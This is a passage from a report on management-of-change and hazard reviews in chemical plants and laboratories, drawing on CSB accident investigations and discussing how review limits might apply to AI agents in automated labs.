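Changes can add up even if someone reviews each one properly. For example, a reactor's cooling might be able to remove 100 kilowatts of heat while the process produces 60. If six changes over several years each raise the heat output by 10%, the sixth takes it to about 106 kilowatts, which is more than the cooling can remove. Reviewers who compared each proposal only with the previous version would see a modest increase each time.

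Checking each proposal against the fixed limit would prevent this, but interactions between changes are harder to spot. A plant might switch to a slower reagent one year, after confirming that it reacts completely in the four hours allowed. The next year, someone might shorten the wait to two hours because the product forms early. If the second reviewer doesn't know why the plant allowed four hours, unreacted reagent will reach the quench.

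OSHA requires a revalidation every five years, which is meant to catch such effects. A team with the same qualifications as the original one compares the hazard analysis with the current process and updates the analysis. The employer must keep the original analysis and every revalidation for the life of the process, so the team can see how much the process has changed since the first study.

In practice, the revalidation team depends on the records of the changes. Bridges and Massello looked at these records at more than 40 sites over 15 years, and at many sites the records contained no information about the risk review. Some forms had only a ticked box to show whether the change required a review. A team that receives such a form has to assess the change again, possibly years after the plant made it.

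Five years between revalidations is also a long time to run with an unnoticed problem. An agent that changed its chemistry once a week would make about 260 changes in that time.

### People and hours

The NSW Department of Planning recommends a team of about five to eight people, including engineers, managers, operating staff and, for an existing plant, experienced maintenance staff. The chair should know the method well and be independent of the plant's operator. The U.S. Department of Energy accepts two or three people for a what-if study of a simple process. Bridges and Massello stop the meeting if the senior operator or the process engineer has to leave.

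OSHA's minimum requirements for the team don't mention a chemist. That may be adequate for a new pump, but a team reviewing a new reagent could lack the person most likely to know how it reacts with water.

For research work, Mocellin and colleagues want the HAZOP team to include the person who developed the idea, along with technicians, analysts, equipment specialists and the maintenance manager. An agent complicates this because a HAZOP begins with someone explaining the design intent. If the agent chose the reagent, a chemist has to understand the choice well enough to explain it and answer the team's questions.

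Good leaders are also scarce, at least by Bridges and Massello's standards. They want leaders to have ten years of hands-on experience, and their firm has certified only about 280 of the roughly 6,000 people it has trained. The firm sells both training and studies, so it has some commercial interest in strict standards.

The Department of Energy estimates how long each method takes, using figures from a 1992 industry guideline. The team leader and the scribe, who writes up the worksheet, do most of the preparation, and the whole team attends the meetings.

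| Method | Process | Preparation | Meetings | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What-if | Simple | 4–8 hours | 4–8 hours | 1–2 days |
| What-if | Complex | 1–3 days | 3–5 days | 1–3 weeks |
| What-if with checklist | Simple | 6–12 hours | 6–12 hours | 4–8 hours |
| What-if with checklist | Complex | 1–3 days | 4–7 days | 1–3 weeks |
| HAZOP | Simple | 8–12 hours | 1–3 days | 2–6 days |
| HAZOP | Complex | 2–4 days | 1–4 weeks | 2–6 weeks |

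Bridges and Massello give more recent figures for a continuous process with 100 nodes. They say a typical study takes 200 hours of meetings, or two hours per node, and 1,070 hours of staff time in total. Under their own rules, such as using a dedicated scribe and not projecting the notes on a screen, they say the meetings take 60 hours, or 36 minutes per node, and total staff time is 440 hours, although the entries in their table add up to 480. They also say the faster study finds 500 accident scenarios, compared with 400. These are a consultancy's figures for its own method, so the two hours per node may be a better guide to what most companies achieve.

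A HAZOP team can't work at full speed all day. Bridges and Massello repeat the long-standing advice to meet for no more than four or five hours a day. At that rate, 200 hours of meetings would take 40 to 50 days.

Small reviews are much quicker. Bridges and Massello consider 15 to 20 deviations an hour achievable, so a well-run team could discuss the eight rows in the reagent example in about half an hour. Studying the later steps would take longer, and testing the effect of water in the laboratory could easily take longer than the meeting.

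### What a team can miss

A HAZOP team can find only the hazards it can imagine or has data for, because the guide words prompt questions that the team must answer from its own knowledge and documents. Mocellin and colleagues warn that the method's formal structure can make a team wrongly believe its analysis is complete. Combinations of failures are especially easy to miss because the method considers deviations one at a time. They also say that research teams may overlook less obvious reactivity hazards, such as incompatible chemicals and materials that react with themselves.

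Bridges and Massello estimate that any team misses 10–20% of the accident scenarios that another team would find, and 5–10% of the most serious ones. They don't explain how they measured this. The true share could be higher, because comparing two teams would not reveal scenarios that both missed. *HAZOP Automation/Augmentation with AI*, a slide presentation on Purdue University's website, notes that US accident investigators routinely identify inadequate hazard analysis as a root cause. It proposes language models as one way to help teams.

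A team can notice missing data more easily than a hazard it hasn't thought of, provided it admits that it doesn't know. The Department of Energy's handbook includes a sample what-if study of a hydrogen fluoride supply, in which the team asks what would happen if a cylinder arrived containing some other material. The team enters the consequence as "unknown" and recommends an investigation.

Some companies try to get the data before they need it. AIChE (2017) describes a manufacturing site that screens each new product. Laboratory and safety staff first decide whether anyone can safely work with it in the laboratory, and the site will not make a product that fails this stage. A laboratory study then examines the reactions, and a second evaluation follows.

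A HAZOP team won't ask for data it doesn't know it lacks. The incompatible starting materials in Molecule.one's project with Gemini could have got past a HAZOP this way. Applying the guide word "other than" to the reaction would have prompted the team to ask what else the materials might do together. But if everyone present had believed the materials were compatible, the team would probably have written "no hazard" and moved on to the next row.

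## What happened when changes in chemistry were poorly reviewed?

In several of the accidents below, a chemist checked the change before it went ahead, by running a test or estimating a boiling point, but the check covered only part of what the change could affect. Most of the detail comes from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot regulate or issue fines.

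### A new way to make the catalyst

CONDEA Vista made linear alkyl benzene, a detergent ingredient, at a plant in Baltimore. Operators added powdered aluminium chloride to the reactor as a catalyst. Around July 1998, the plant began adding powdered aluminium instead. The metal reacted with hydrogen chloride in the reactor to form aluminium chloride, so the catalyst was the same, but the reactor now also contained metal. The CSB described what followed in *Management of Change* (2001), a bulletin on two accidents.

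Aluminium powder is denser than aluminium chloride, and the plant at first fed in too much of it. The stirrer couldn't keep it suspended. It settled, built up as sludge and blocked the outlet at the bottom of the reactor.

When the plant shut down for maintenance in October, operators couldn't drain the vessel. Neither high-pressure nitrogen nor several hours of flushing with oil cleared the outlet. The operators drew off the excess liquid through a side nozzle, took a sample of the sludge and asked a plant chemist how to dissolve the rest.

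The chemist put fresh aluminium powder in water and saw no reaction. The sludge did react with water, giving off heat and a white acidic gas, but the chemist still judged water a suitable solvent. An engineer then estimated the volume of solids, the energy they might release and the heat that water could absorb. The two recommended adding eight parts of water to one part of solids as fast as possible, to limit the temperature rise.

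This partial hazard review included a test and a calculation but left out a lot. Gas could escape freely from the chemist's bench test, whereas the reactor was much more enclosed and held far more sludge. The test on fresh aluminium was also misleading because the sludge also contained aluminium chloride, which reacts with water to give hydrogen chloride. Hydrogen chloride attacks the metal and releases hydrogen. At higher temperatures, water can also react with the metal directly. The plan needed a fast, uninterrupted flow of water, because a slow flow would start the reaction without absorbing enough heat.

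Operators added the water. The temperature reading rose by 5 to 10 °C and levelled off, and the chemist and engineer went home. The sensor was in a stagnant pipe between the reactor and another vessel, so it did not measure the temperature of the sludge.

The shift supervisor then suggested a short burst of steam through the bottom nozzle, and the process supervisor, who hadn't been at the plant that day, agreed by telephone. The written instruction for the night shift was one line long and didn't mention a short burst. The night supervisor had an operator inject steam continuously, and within minutes the reactor exploded. Three people suffered burns, a fourth hurt his back in a fall, and the damage came to about $13 million.

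The CSB concentrates on the improvised cleaning. It argues that a hazard analysis could have helped identify the problems, and that a technical manager who had to approve the plan might have spotted its faults. The bulletin doesn't report whether or how the plant reviewed the July switch to aluminium, and the CSB notes that its bulletins do not cover every cause of an accident. But the July change put the metal in the reactor, and a reviewer who traced the aluminium through the rest of the process would have had to ask where unreacted metal would collect and what operators would use to clean it out.

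### A dye, a larger kettle and an old fax

Morton International made a fuel dye, Yellow 96, in Paterson, New Jersey, from ortho-nitrochlorobenzene (o-NCB) and an amine. The reactor exploded on 8 April 1998. The CSB's *Chemical Manufacturing Incident* traces the causes through about ten years of changes.

Morton's researchers in England had added the o-NCB in four equal portions and let the reaction subside after each one. If the cooling failed, only about a quarter of the total heat could still be released. In late 1989 the Paterson plant began adding everything at the start and then heating it. The plant did this to protect workers, since fewer additions meant less contact with o-NCB. But the whole charge could now react at once, and Morton did not assess that hazard.

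The English team had also faxed Paterson a review of the process in April 1989. It recommended testing how fast the mixture could react and decompose under the worst conditions, and fitting emergency equipment, but Morton did neither. The safety information that Paterson used to design the process mentioned the heat of the intended reaction, but not that the dye begins to decompose at 195 °C. The process ran at about 150 °C. In 1995 a hazard analysis team answered the question "What if runaway reaction occurs?" with "Not Applicable".

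In 1996 the plant moved the process from 1,000-gallon to 2,000-gallon kettles (about 3,800 and 7,600 litres) and made each batch 9% larger. Together these changes cut the cooling surface per gallon by about 10%. Under Morton's own definition, both changes needed an MOC review, but nobody did one. The batch sheet still specified the smaller kettle, with the old volumes crossed out and the new ones handwritten.

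About 5 of 25 batches overheated before the change, and 3 of 6 did afterwards. With so few batches, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in six. The operators' notes were clearer evidence of a problem. On one batch sheet from 1997, an operator wrote "cooling water of no use". Supervisors who knew about the high temperatures saw them as a quality problem, and the batch sheet itself mentioned only lower yield and quality.

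The batch that exploded probably started too warm and received steam for too long and cooling water too late. The intended reaction then heated the mixture until the dye decomposed. One operator saw the temperature reading climb from 190 to 260 °C in under 30 seconds. The kettle had about 28 square inches of emergency vent area, and Morton later calculated that it had needed 116. The explosion injured nine workers, two of them seriously, and spattered the neighbourhood with dye and o-NCB.

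The CSB thinks an MOC review in 1996 would probably have given Morton another chance to discover the hazard. This is plausible but not certain, because the 1995 team had already examined the process and seen no runaway reaction to worry about, and a team with the same documents could well have agreed a year later. A review would have helped only if it had led someone to find the old fax, order the missing tests or read the temperature charts.

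### A 12% larger order

Synthron made acrylic polymers in Morganton, North Carolina. In January 2006 it had an order for 12% more of an additive than its standard recipe produced. The plant superintendent scaled up the recipe to avoid running two half-size batches. The CSB's *Runaway Chemical Reaction and Vapor Cloud Explosion* (2007) explains how this increase more than doubled the heat output.

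Polymers form when small molecules called monomers link into chains. The CSB's figures imply that operators normally put about a quarter of the monomer into the reactor at the start. They fed in the rest slowly. The superintendent put almost all the extra monomer into the first charge, which raised the amount of monomer in it by 45%. The plant was also short of one solvent, which boils at 81 °C. Managers replaced half the missing amount with a solvent that boils at 111 °C and went without the rest.

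Boiling cooled the reactor. Heat from the reaction turned solvent and monomer to vapour, and a condenser above the reactor turned the vapour back to liquid. A mixture that boils at a higher temperature also reacts at a higher temperature, and therefore faster. The CSB found that the new mixture boiled almost 5 °C higher and had 27% more monomer in each litre. Its peak heat output was at least 2.3 times that of the standard recipe and exceeded what the condenser could remove. The pressure rose, which raised the boiling point and sped up the reaction further.

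Managers did ask for a review. The plant chemist, three weeks into the job, estimated that the change in solvents would raise the boiling point of the solvent mixture by about 1 °C. That may have been roughly right for the solvents alone, but nobody considered the effect of the extra monomer. The plant also had no record of how much heat the condenser could remove, because an earlier manager had set batch sizes by raising them gradually until the equipment neared a limit.

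Workers had fastened the reactor's hatch with 4 of its 18 clamps, which was normal practice there. The hatch began to leak at less than a third of the reactor's rated pressure, and solvent vapour filled the building and ignited. The explosion killed one worker, injured 14 people and destroyed the plant. A company that required a review only for changes of more than 20% would have let this batch go ahead.

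### When the small tests went well

T2 Laboratories made a petrol additive in Jacksonville, Florida. In the first step, molten sodium reacted with an organic liquid in the solvent diglyme. According to the CSB's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), one of the owners, a chemist, ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor. The small reactor sometimes needed heating but never cooling.

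The production reactor held 2,450 gallons, or about 9,300 litres. If it had the same shape as the glass reactor, it had about a twentieth of the wall area per litre. The first full-size batch overheated unexpectedly, and T2 added cooling to that step.

The small tests had also missed a second reaction. When the CSB tested the recipe after the accident, it found that sodium reacts violently with the solvent, diglyme, above about 199 °C. The solvent could become a reagent, much as the Molecule.one chemists feared with DMSO. The chemist reported that the 110 successful tests never went above 193 °C, about 6 degrees too low to reveal this reaction.

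On 19 December 2007, a reactor at T2 Laboratories exploded during batch 175 when the cooling was insufficient. The explosion had the force of about 1,400 pounds (635 kg) of TNT, killed four people and injured 32. T2 had increased its batch size by a third in July 2005, at batch 42, and the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found no record of any analysis of the change. The fire after the explosion destroyed documents on later batches, so the missing record is weak evidence that nobody did an analysis. One of T2's design consultants had earlier said the company needed a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), but the CSB found no evidence that T2 ever did one.

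The CSB concluded that insufficient cooling set off the runaway reaction and that T2 had never recognised the hazard. It doesn't list the larger batches among the causes. They gave the reaction more energy to release and probably reduced the cooling margin, but nobody has shown that the original batch size would have been safe.

*Lab-scale process safety management* (Langerman, 2009) describes a process that worked in the laboratory and at kilogram scale but then destroyed a pilot plant, a small production unit for trying out a process. For the first run in the plant's 400-litre reactor, the staff used a new catalyst that they had not tried at kilogram scale. It produced much more heat, and the mixture detonated. Corrosion had weakened the reactor's cooling, the vent was too small, and the operator didn't understand what the rapid temperature rise meant.

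Langerman, a safety consultant, gives no date or place, and the starting materials he names would not make the product he names. His account is therefore weak evidence, but it describes an easy mistake to make. The staff changed the catalyst and the scale in the same run, so they could infer little about the effect of either change from their earlier success.

### A change that nobody planned

The other accident in the CSB's 2001 bulletin happened at the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington. In November 1998, a storm cut the power and stopped the refinery while a tall drum was filling with hot, tarry oil. About a day and a half later, the supervisor and operators had to empty the drum, which was only 7% full, and they had no written procedure for this. An internal team had recommended one after a similar problem in 1996, but nobody completed it.

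The bottom of the drum felt cool, and sensors on its outside read about 230 °F (110 °C), compared with 800 °F for a typical full drum. The staff decided that they could safely open it after injecting some steam. But only the material next to the wall had cooled. The core was still hot enough to break down the oil into vapour, and when the workers opened the drum, the vapour caught fire and killed six people. A heat-transfer calculation would have shown that the contents needed weeks to cool, but no engineer attended the meeting.

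Nobody had proposed a new chemical or new equipment, so a procedure that began with a change request might never have started. The CSB therefore wants MOC to cover abnormal situations and departures from normal operating conditions as well as planned changes. An article in Loss Prevention Bulletin (2019) on accidents in the French ARIA database also discusses both involuntary and deliberate changes. Automated laboratories will have involuntary changes too, such as a blocked dispenser that leaves half the reagent out of a vial. If an agent improvises a remedy, that remedy needs review as much as a planned substitution would.

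### Why a good first run proves little

Synthron's reactor exploded on the first batch of the new recipe, and the pilot plant detonated on its first run with the new catalyst. The other changes took longer to cause harm. CONDEA Vista ran for about three months with aluminium, Morton for up to two years with the larger kettle, and T2 for 29 months and more than 130 batches at the larger size.

At Morton and T2, the change probably reduced a safety margin without eliminating it, so an accident also required something else to go wrong, such as a warm start or a cooling failure. If a change gives each batch a 1% chance of running away, there is about a 90% chance that ten trial batches will all go well. An agent that learned only from results would have counted most of T2's batches as successes and had no reason to stop.

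The harm also tended to appear away from the step people had changed. CONDEA Vista changed what went into the reactor, and the trouble began at the outlet and became most serious during cleaning. Synthron changed a recipe without changing the condenser or the hatch for the new batches, and both failed. Morton's larger kettle needed a bigger vent, but nobody had changed the vent for the new batches.

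### Does MOC prevent accidents?

Investigators study accidents, so their reports leave out the reviews that worked and the unreviewed changes that did no harm. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) also generally picks very severe cases. Plants change so often that almost any accident follows some change, so with hindsight investigators can mistakenly blame a change that didn't cause the accident.

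In November 2024, a sugar ingredient decomposed in a reactor at Givaudan's caramel colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, causing an explosion that killed two workers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2026) concluded that the company had not understood the reaction and that the relief system needed to be about four times larger. The reactor had come from another site, and workers had modified and installed it in 2021, but the CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) does not list management of change among its five safety issues. The agency does recommend, on its web page *Givaudan Sense Colour Explosion* (2026), that future hazard reviews cover any process change that could affect the design of a relief system.

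Piong, Chin and colleagues (2017), in *The Contribution of Management of Change to Process Safety Accident*, classified the causes of 630 accidents from American, European and Japanese databases. They attributed 149 of 1,633 causes, or 9.1%, to MOC failures, which ranked sixth, behind process hazard analysis at 17.7%. They sometimes describe the 9.1% as a share of accidents, but most accidents had several causes. If they counted MOC at most once per accident, it contributed to about 24% of them.

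Of those 149 failures, 68 involved changes that someone had requested, such as modifications to raise output or improve quality. Another 46 followed breakdowns, when staff were in a hurry to restart. Temporary changes, the category that includes chemical substitution, accounted for only 15.

Other studies give quite different figures. *Analysis of key contributors to process safety incidents*, a review of 63 cases, puts MOC at 14%. *Factors contributing to US chemical plant process safety incidents* (Wang, Henriksen and colleagues, 2021) ranked the contributing factors in 79 incidents at US chemical manufacturers, giving more weight to severe incidents. MOC was not among the top nine, but it was among the five parts of the PSM standard cited most often in OSHA's inspections of the same industry. Piong and colleagues also repeat an earlier paper's claim that 80% of large accidents trace back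 to MOC failures, which is hard to reconcile with any of these counts.

Some of the spread must come from how researchers label causes. A researcher could fairly label Synthron's accident a failure of MOC, hazard analysis, training or design. Someone who relied on the CSB's listed causes would leave T2 out of the MOC total, while someone who started from batch 42 might include it.

Even if these studies agreed on the share of accidents attributed to MOC failures, that share wouldn't show how well MOC works. That also depends on how many changes were reviewed, and none of the studies counts the changes that went well. Imagine 1,000 changes, of which 900 were reviewed and 100 were not, with 20 accidents in each group. MOC failures would account for half the accidents, and an unreviewed change would be nine times as likely to end in one. If each group had 500 changes instead, the same 40 accidents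 would suggest that review made no difference.

Such a comparison could still mislead, because companies that skip reviews are probably careless in other ways too. Synthron had no engineers, no formal hazard analysis and a hatch with 14 clamps missing. A management-of-change form would not have fixed any of that, although a competent reviewer might have asked how much heat the condenser could remove.

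## Can the method work in laboratories, where experiments change daily?

Management of change (MOC) needs a baseline to compare a change with. A chemical plant has a written design, safe limits and a hazard analysis, so a reviewer can check how a new reagent would affect each of them. A research chemist may run a reaction once, look at the result and try something different the same day. The American Chemical Society's *Identifying and Evaluating Hazards in Research Laboratories* (2015) calls research "synonymous with change". The society wrote this guide because the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) asked for one after a 2010 explosion at Texas Tech University. The CSB had concluded that existing hazard evaluation standards suited industry and did not transfer to academic laboratories.

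Laboratories also lack safety data. *Pharmaceutical industry best practices in lessons learned* (Sayle and Mayfield, 2017) reports that PubChem, a public database of 91 million compounds, had safety information for 11,487 of them, or about one in 8,000. Medicinal chemists routinely make compounds that nobody has made before, so a reviewer can't look up how those compounds behave.

### A baseline for a family of experiments

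Langerman proposed an answer to this objection in 2009. He pointed out that most laboratories repeat a limited number of processes, with variations, and tend to use the same few solvents. A laboratory can therefore write its baseline for a repeated set-up instead of for each experiment.

The laboratory lists the hazards of each set-up once, covering much the same matters as the process safety information that OSHA requires of plants. It then decides which changes are routine. Langerman's example for organic synthesis allows boiling under a condenser at up to 130 °C, in steps of no more than 10 °C, with any solvent from an approved list.

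Before making a more substantive change, the researcher writes a short proposal on the same five matters as clause (l)(2) of the US rule. In one of Langerman's examples, a graduate student wants to replace a chlorinated solvent with N-methylpyrrolidone, which isn't on the list. The head of the laboratory reviews the proposal and can notice that the new solvent burns more easily and has different health hazards. Another example concerns azides, nitrogen-rich compounds that can explode. Langerman warns that they may become much more reactive when a molecule has more than one azide group for every four carbon atoms. A chemist could exceed that ratio by choosing a slightly smaller building block for the same reaction.

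Each set-up needs its own limits. DMSO would be a reasonable solvent to list for amide formation but a bad one for work with strong oxidants. A laboratory that used a single list for everything could have approved the combination that Molecule.one's chemists removed. The ceiling matters as much as the step size, because a series of permitted steps can add up to a large change.

Langerman's proposal is less useful if every experiment belongs to a different reaction class, because there is no repeated set-up and each experiment needs its own hazard assessment from the start. But a chemist who finds a promising reaction usually spends some time varying it, and a baseline can cover those variations.

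### How small a change needs a review?

The *Handbook for Process Safety in Laboratories and Pilot Plants* (2023), from AIChE's Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), gives constant change as the reason laboratories need MOC. It includes changes to chemicals, equipment, operating conditions, procedures and staffing, and calls for a formal review and approval process. Applied strictly, this process would require approval for every 5-degree adjustment, a problem that Langerman's preset limits avoid.

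H2Tools, a hydrogen-safety website, advises that the operator, the supervisor and at least one outside expert review even minor changes. They need not rewrite the whole safety plan, but they must document the review and resolve any safety questions before work continues. The site warns that people who have gone home safely for 100 days tend to stop questioning their surroundings.

Such a strict rule makes some sense for hydrogen, because changing a fitting can be enough to cause an accident. *Performing Hazard Analyses and Setting Triggers for Reevaluation in Lab-Scale Chemical Reactions* (Mattox, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes an explosion at the University of Missouri in 2010. Someone had temporarily replaced a gas connector with one that had no switch to stop hydrogen and nitrogen flowing together. Too much hydrogen entered a growth chamber, and the explosion injured four people.

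*Prudent Planning of Experiments*, a chapter from a 1995 National Research Council guide, describes three levels of formality for planning experiments. An experienced chemist may only need to think through the hazards of a straightforward experiment. More hazardous work calls for a discussion with experienced colleagues, and unfamiliar or intrinsically dangerous work calls for a formal, written review. Some work, such as scale-up and experiments at high or low pressure, almost always needs approval. The right level also depends on the person. A distillation that is routine for a doctoral student in synthesis may be hazardous for a professor of theoretical chemistry.

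This saves a lot of effort, but it relies on people to judge their own competence. The American Chemical Society warns that someone who doesn't understand why a precaution exists is unlikely to notice a change that defeats it. It is also unclear how a laboratory would apply the scale to a language model, which may have been trained on thousands of papers about a reaction but have no laboratory experience with it.

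Deciding when to review a change takes less judgement if the triggers are factual. Stony Brook University's *Hazard Reviews & Safety Protocols* tells laboratory directors to review a procedure when anyone substitutes an ingredient, changes a quantity by 25% or more, or gets an unexpected result. Synthron's change of solvent would have triggered such a review. Stony Brook also lets a laboratory define safe limits in advance. Researchers may then change solvents, concentrations and temperatures within those limits without a new review.

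### Merck's review scheme

The drug company Merck formalised its reviews for larger laboratory reactions in 2009. *Merck's Reaction Review Policy* (Wood, Yasuda and colleagues, 2013) describes the scheme, and the chemistry blog Chemjobber quotes many of the details in *Process Wednesday* (2013).

The main trigger for a review is vessel size. Any reaction in a vessel larger than 5 litres needs one, even if the vessel is nearly empty. The chemist discusses the reaction with a supervisor, searches the literature for known hazards, and runs trial reactions while recording the heat they produce. The chemist must also obtain calorimetry data, which show how much heat a small sample gives off as it warms, for the starting materials and products. A scientific adviser and a process safety engineer must then both approve the work.

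A separate review covers hazardous reactions at much smaller scales. Merck added it after a senior chemist isolated less than 5 grams of a diazonium salt, a type of compound that can explode as a dry solid. The published procedure included a warning not to use a metal spatula but didn't explain how dangerous the solid was. The chemist scraped it with a Teflon spatula and it exploded, causing cuts and nerve damage that required surgery. A rule based only on vessel size would not have triggered a review of this experiment. According to Sayle and Mayfield, Merck extended the policy to its discovery chemists in 2012.

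In at least one case, a review made a dangerous reaction usable. A Blaise reaction, in which a bromoester adds to another molecule, had run away at small scale. Merck's safety engineers found that the reaction could start late and then accelerate, and they measured a possible temperature rise of about 200 °C if no heat escaped. They approved it for larger vessels on condition that the chemist stop after adding 3% of the bromoester to confirm that the intended reaction had begun, then repeat the check at 10% and 40%. If the heat is roughly proportional to the amount added, the first 3% could warm the mixture by only about 6 °C.

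In Merck's tests, ordinary aluminium sample pans can make a dangerous material look safe, either because they leak gas that would go on reacting in a full-size vessel or because aluminium itself reacts with many chemicals. The company therefore trained two to five chemists at each site to use pressure-resistant cells made of a more inert alloy.

### Written limits at a national laboratory

The Molecular Foundry, part of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, helps about 1,000 visiting and local researchers a year. Since 2016 it has used a safety form for chemical synthesis. Researchers fill it in and discuss it with a supervisor before starting work. The form sets out what they may vary on their own. The sample form in Mattox and colleagues allows temperatures of 150–250 °C, argon or nitrogen, times of 10 minutes to 3 hours, and 0.5–2 grams of sodium borohydride.

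Going beyond any of these limits is a "trigger for reevaluation", as is a chemical substitution, a larger vessel or a change in containment. The researcher must stop, assess the change and talk to the supervisor again. One of the paper's examples is replacing sodium borohydride with lithium aluminium hydride, which is much more reactive and may cause a violent reaction.

Researchers must also stop if a reaction raises safety questions, even if it stays within the agreed limits. A researcher at the University of Hawaii lost an arm in 2016 when static electricity ignited a tank of hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide. According to Mattox and colleagues, the researcher had modified the method without a risk assessment and had noticed a small ignition the day before. Under the Foundry's rules, that ignition alone would have required a new discussion.

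### Is it worth the researchers' time?

Merck's chemists report that their scheme adds one day of testing on average, and longer for more hazardous reactions. That delay seems reasonable for a batch that produces a kilogram or more, but not for each well in a large screen.

Suppose a research group has eight chemists who each make ten changes a week, and each review takes half an hour. Reviewing every change would take 40 hours, which is the supervisor's whole week. Under the H2Tools rule, the reviews would also take up an outside expert's week. If preset limits covered nine out of ten changes, reviewing the rest would take four hours.

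Hatt (2023), writing for the Molecular Foundry, reports that some users object to the time the form takes. Mattox told Hatt that she later hears from users who have introduced it in their own laboratories. She called the process "amazingly effective" at preventing accidents, but Hatt gives no figures. Langerman says his approach would not create a significant bottleneck, but he gives no measurements either. He quotes an estimate that universities have 10 to 50 times the accident rate of the chemical industry, although he also says that nobody tracks laboratory accidents well.

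The evidence for a benefit therefore comes mostly from individual accidents. In the Texas Tech case, a student scaled up an energetic material from 100 milligrams to 10 grams and lost three fingers when it exploded. The University of Illinois allows at most a threefold increase at each scale-up, so the hundredfold increase would have taken five steps there. Some unstable solids explode without warning, so small steps might not have been enough. But even in a brief review, someone could have asked whether the student needed 10 grams.

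On this evidence, setting limits once for a repeated set-up looks well worth the effort, but reviewing every small change probably isn't, except when the experiment uses materials such as hydrogen.

### When small scale protects people

*Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, a review of the technology and related policy, notes that the small quantities in these laboratories limit the scale of most incidents. In the dye reactions in Aspuru-Guzik, for example, each well held 0.2 millilitres and about 2 millionths of a mole of starting material. Even a vigorous reaction releasing 300 kilojoules per mole would produce only 0.6 joules, enough to warm the well by about 1 °C.

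Much of this protection comes from dilution. If an agent made the same volume of solution 100 times as concentrated, the same calculation would give a temperature rise of about 100 °C. A small well would still lose heat quickly and contain little material, but it could boil or burst. Agents therefore need a limit on concentration as well as volume.

Toxic chemicals can injure someone in amounts far too small to cause a fire. Sayle and Mayfield give the example of dimethylmercury, which is hazardous to handle even with gloves. The product of a reaction may also be dangerous. The National Academies advise chemists to treat a new product mixture as hazardous until they know what it contains, and to protect the people who analyse it. In an automated laboratory, those people might include a technician clearing a blocked needle.

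Unstable solids are another exception, as Merck's chemist discovered. The University of Auckland's *SMOU potentially explosive reactions* (2025) requires a blast shield for any reaction involving diazonium compounds, whatever the quantity, but for strong oxidants only above 500 millilitres. A dilute solution of an unstable compound might be safe in a well but leave a dangerous residue when it dries around a cap or valve.

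Running many small reactions also brings back some of the hazards of large ones. Waste bottles mix the contents of many wells, and other shared equipment can combine chemicals from experiments that were safe separately. Mattox and colleagues describe two researchers using the same vacuum line in turn. The first leaves an ammonia compound in the line's cold trap, where it reacts with hydrochloric acid added by the second.

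Small vessels give less protection when nobody is there to deal with a fault. A fire in a few millilitres of solvent would do little harm if someone put it out, but overnight it could spread to the stock bottles. Florida State University repeats National Research Council advice that unattended experiments must not release hazardous substances if the electricity, cooling water or inert gas fails. Robots may miss accidents that a person would see at once. *PREVENT* (2025), a paper on mobile laboratory robots, explains that their usual navigation sensors do not detect small hazards such as a spill or a dropped vial.

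### When an agent replaces the researcher

Researchers at the Molecular Foundry commonly want to go past their original limits once they have seen some results. The same would probably happen with an agent, but an agent can interpret results within minutes and work through the night, so it could reach its limits several times a day. If each request needed a conversation with a supervisor, requests would soon pile up.

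Fewer people would be watching, too. In the dye campaign, the agent worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from a researcher. This was fairly safe because it was only measuring reactions that people had already prepared. An agent that also ran reactions overnight would have only its sensor data. It might record a low yield and miss the gas or small ignition that should have stopped the work. *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers*, a paper on biological laboratories, expects staff to notice an unfamiliar type of experiment today, but warns that this safeguard may weaken as automation increases.

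Software can enforce limits more consistently than a busy supervisor. In the dye campaign, it blocked or deferred 12 of the agent's requests, and the agent never exceeded its measurement budget. But the checks did not assess whether the chemistry was hazardous. People could also bypass the approval step. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher wanted to raise the measurement limit from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign record. Bypassing approval was harmless for a count of measurements but would be more serious for a temperature or a list of reagents.

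Researchers also know things about their laboratory that nobody has written down, such as which cooling bath runs warm or which bottle has been open for a year. Aspuru-Guzik's agent worked from project records and literature searches, so it would not have known these things. Langerman estimates that about 40% of laboratory workers, mostly students, leave each year, so laboratories already lose such knowledge quickly. Written limits would help new students as well as agents, provided the limits include the reasons for them. An agent that knew only to avoid metal spatulas might choose a Teflon one, as Merck's chemist did.

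## How much can one substitution alter the hazard?

Replacing one reagent can make an experiment release several times as much heat, even if the temperature, volume and concentration stay the same. A chemist can estimate the change in heat with a short calculation, but this leaves out some serious hazards.

### From heat per mole to degrees

The adiabatic temperature rise is how much a reaction mixture would heat up if none of the heat of reaction escaped. A large vessel comes close to this when its cooling fails. The formula is:

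temperature rise = (heat released per mole × concentration) ÷ (density × specific heat)

The first bracket is the heat released per litre of mixture. The second is the heat needed to warm that litre by one kelvin (K), the same step as one degree Celsius. The concentration is that of the ingredient that runs out first.

A reaction that releases 100 kilojoules (kJ) per mole, in a solvent that stores 1.75 kJ per litre per kelvin, could warm the mixture by about 29 K at 0.5 moles per litre and by about 114 K at 2 moles per litre. With a substitute reagent that releases 250 kJ per mole, the rise at the higher concentration could be about 286 K.

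These figures are illustrative. A real mixture would rarely warm by 286 K in this simple way, because the solvent would boil first or something would decompose and add more heat.

The assumed heats are fairly ordinary, though. ESCIS's *Thermal Process Safety* (1993), a booklet from the Swiss chemical industry's safety commission, lists typical values from 55 kJ per mole for neutralising hydrochloric acid to 560 for one kind of hydrogenation. Moving to another reaction class could therefore change the heat tenfold. Substituting a closely related compound usually changes it much less. For example, TEMPO and 4-hydroxy-TEMPO probably release similar amounts of heat, since the same part of each molecule reacts.

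Changing the solvent also changes the temperature rise. Water absorbs more than twice as much heat per kilogram per degree as most organic liquids, so the 114 K rise would be about 48 K in water.

*Thermal Process Safety* (Stoessel, 2020) uses the temperature rise to grade how severe an accident could be. A rise below 50 K is low in severity if no pressure builds up, and a rise above 200 K is high. The three cases above fall into the low, medium and high bands. A small rise is less severe because the reactants run out before the mixture gets hot enough to react much faster. If the possible rise is large, the reaction can accelerate enormously while most of the reactants are still there.

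### How much reagent is waiting to react

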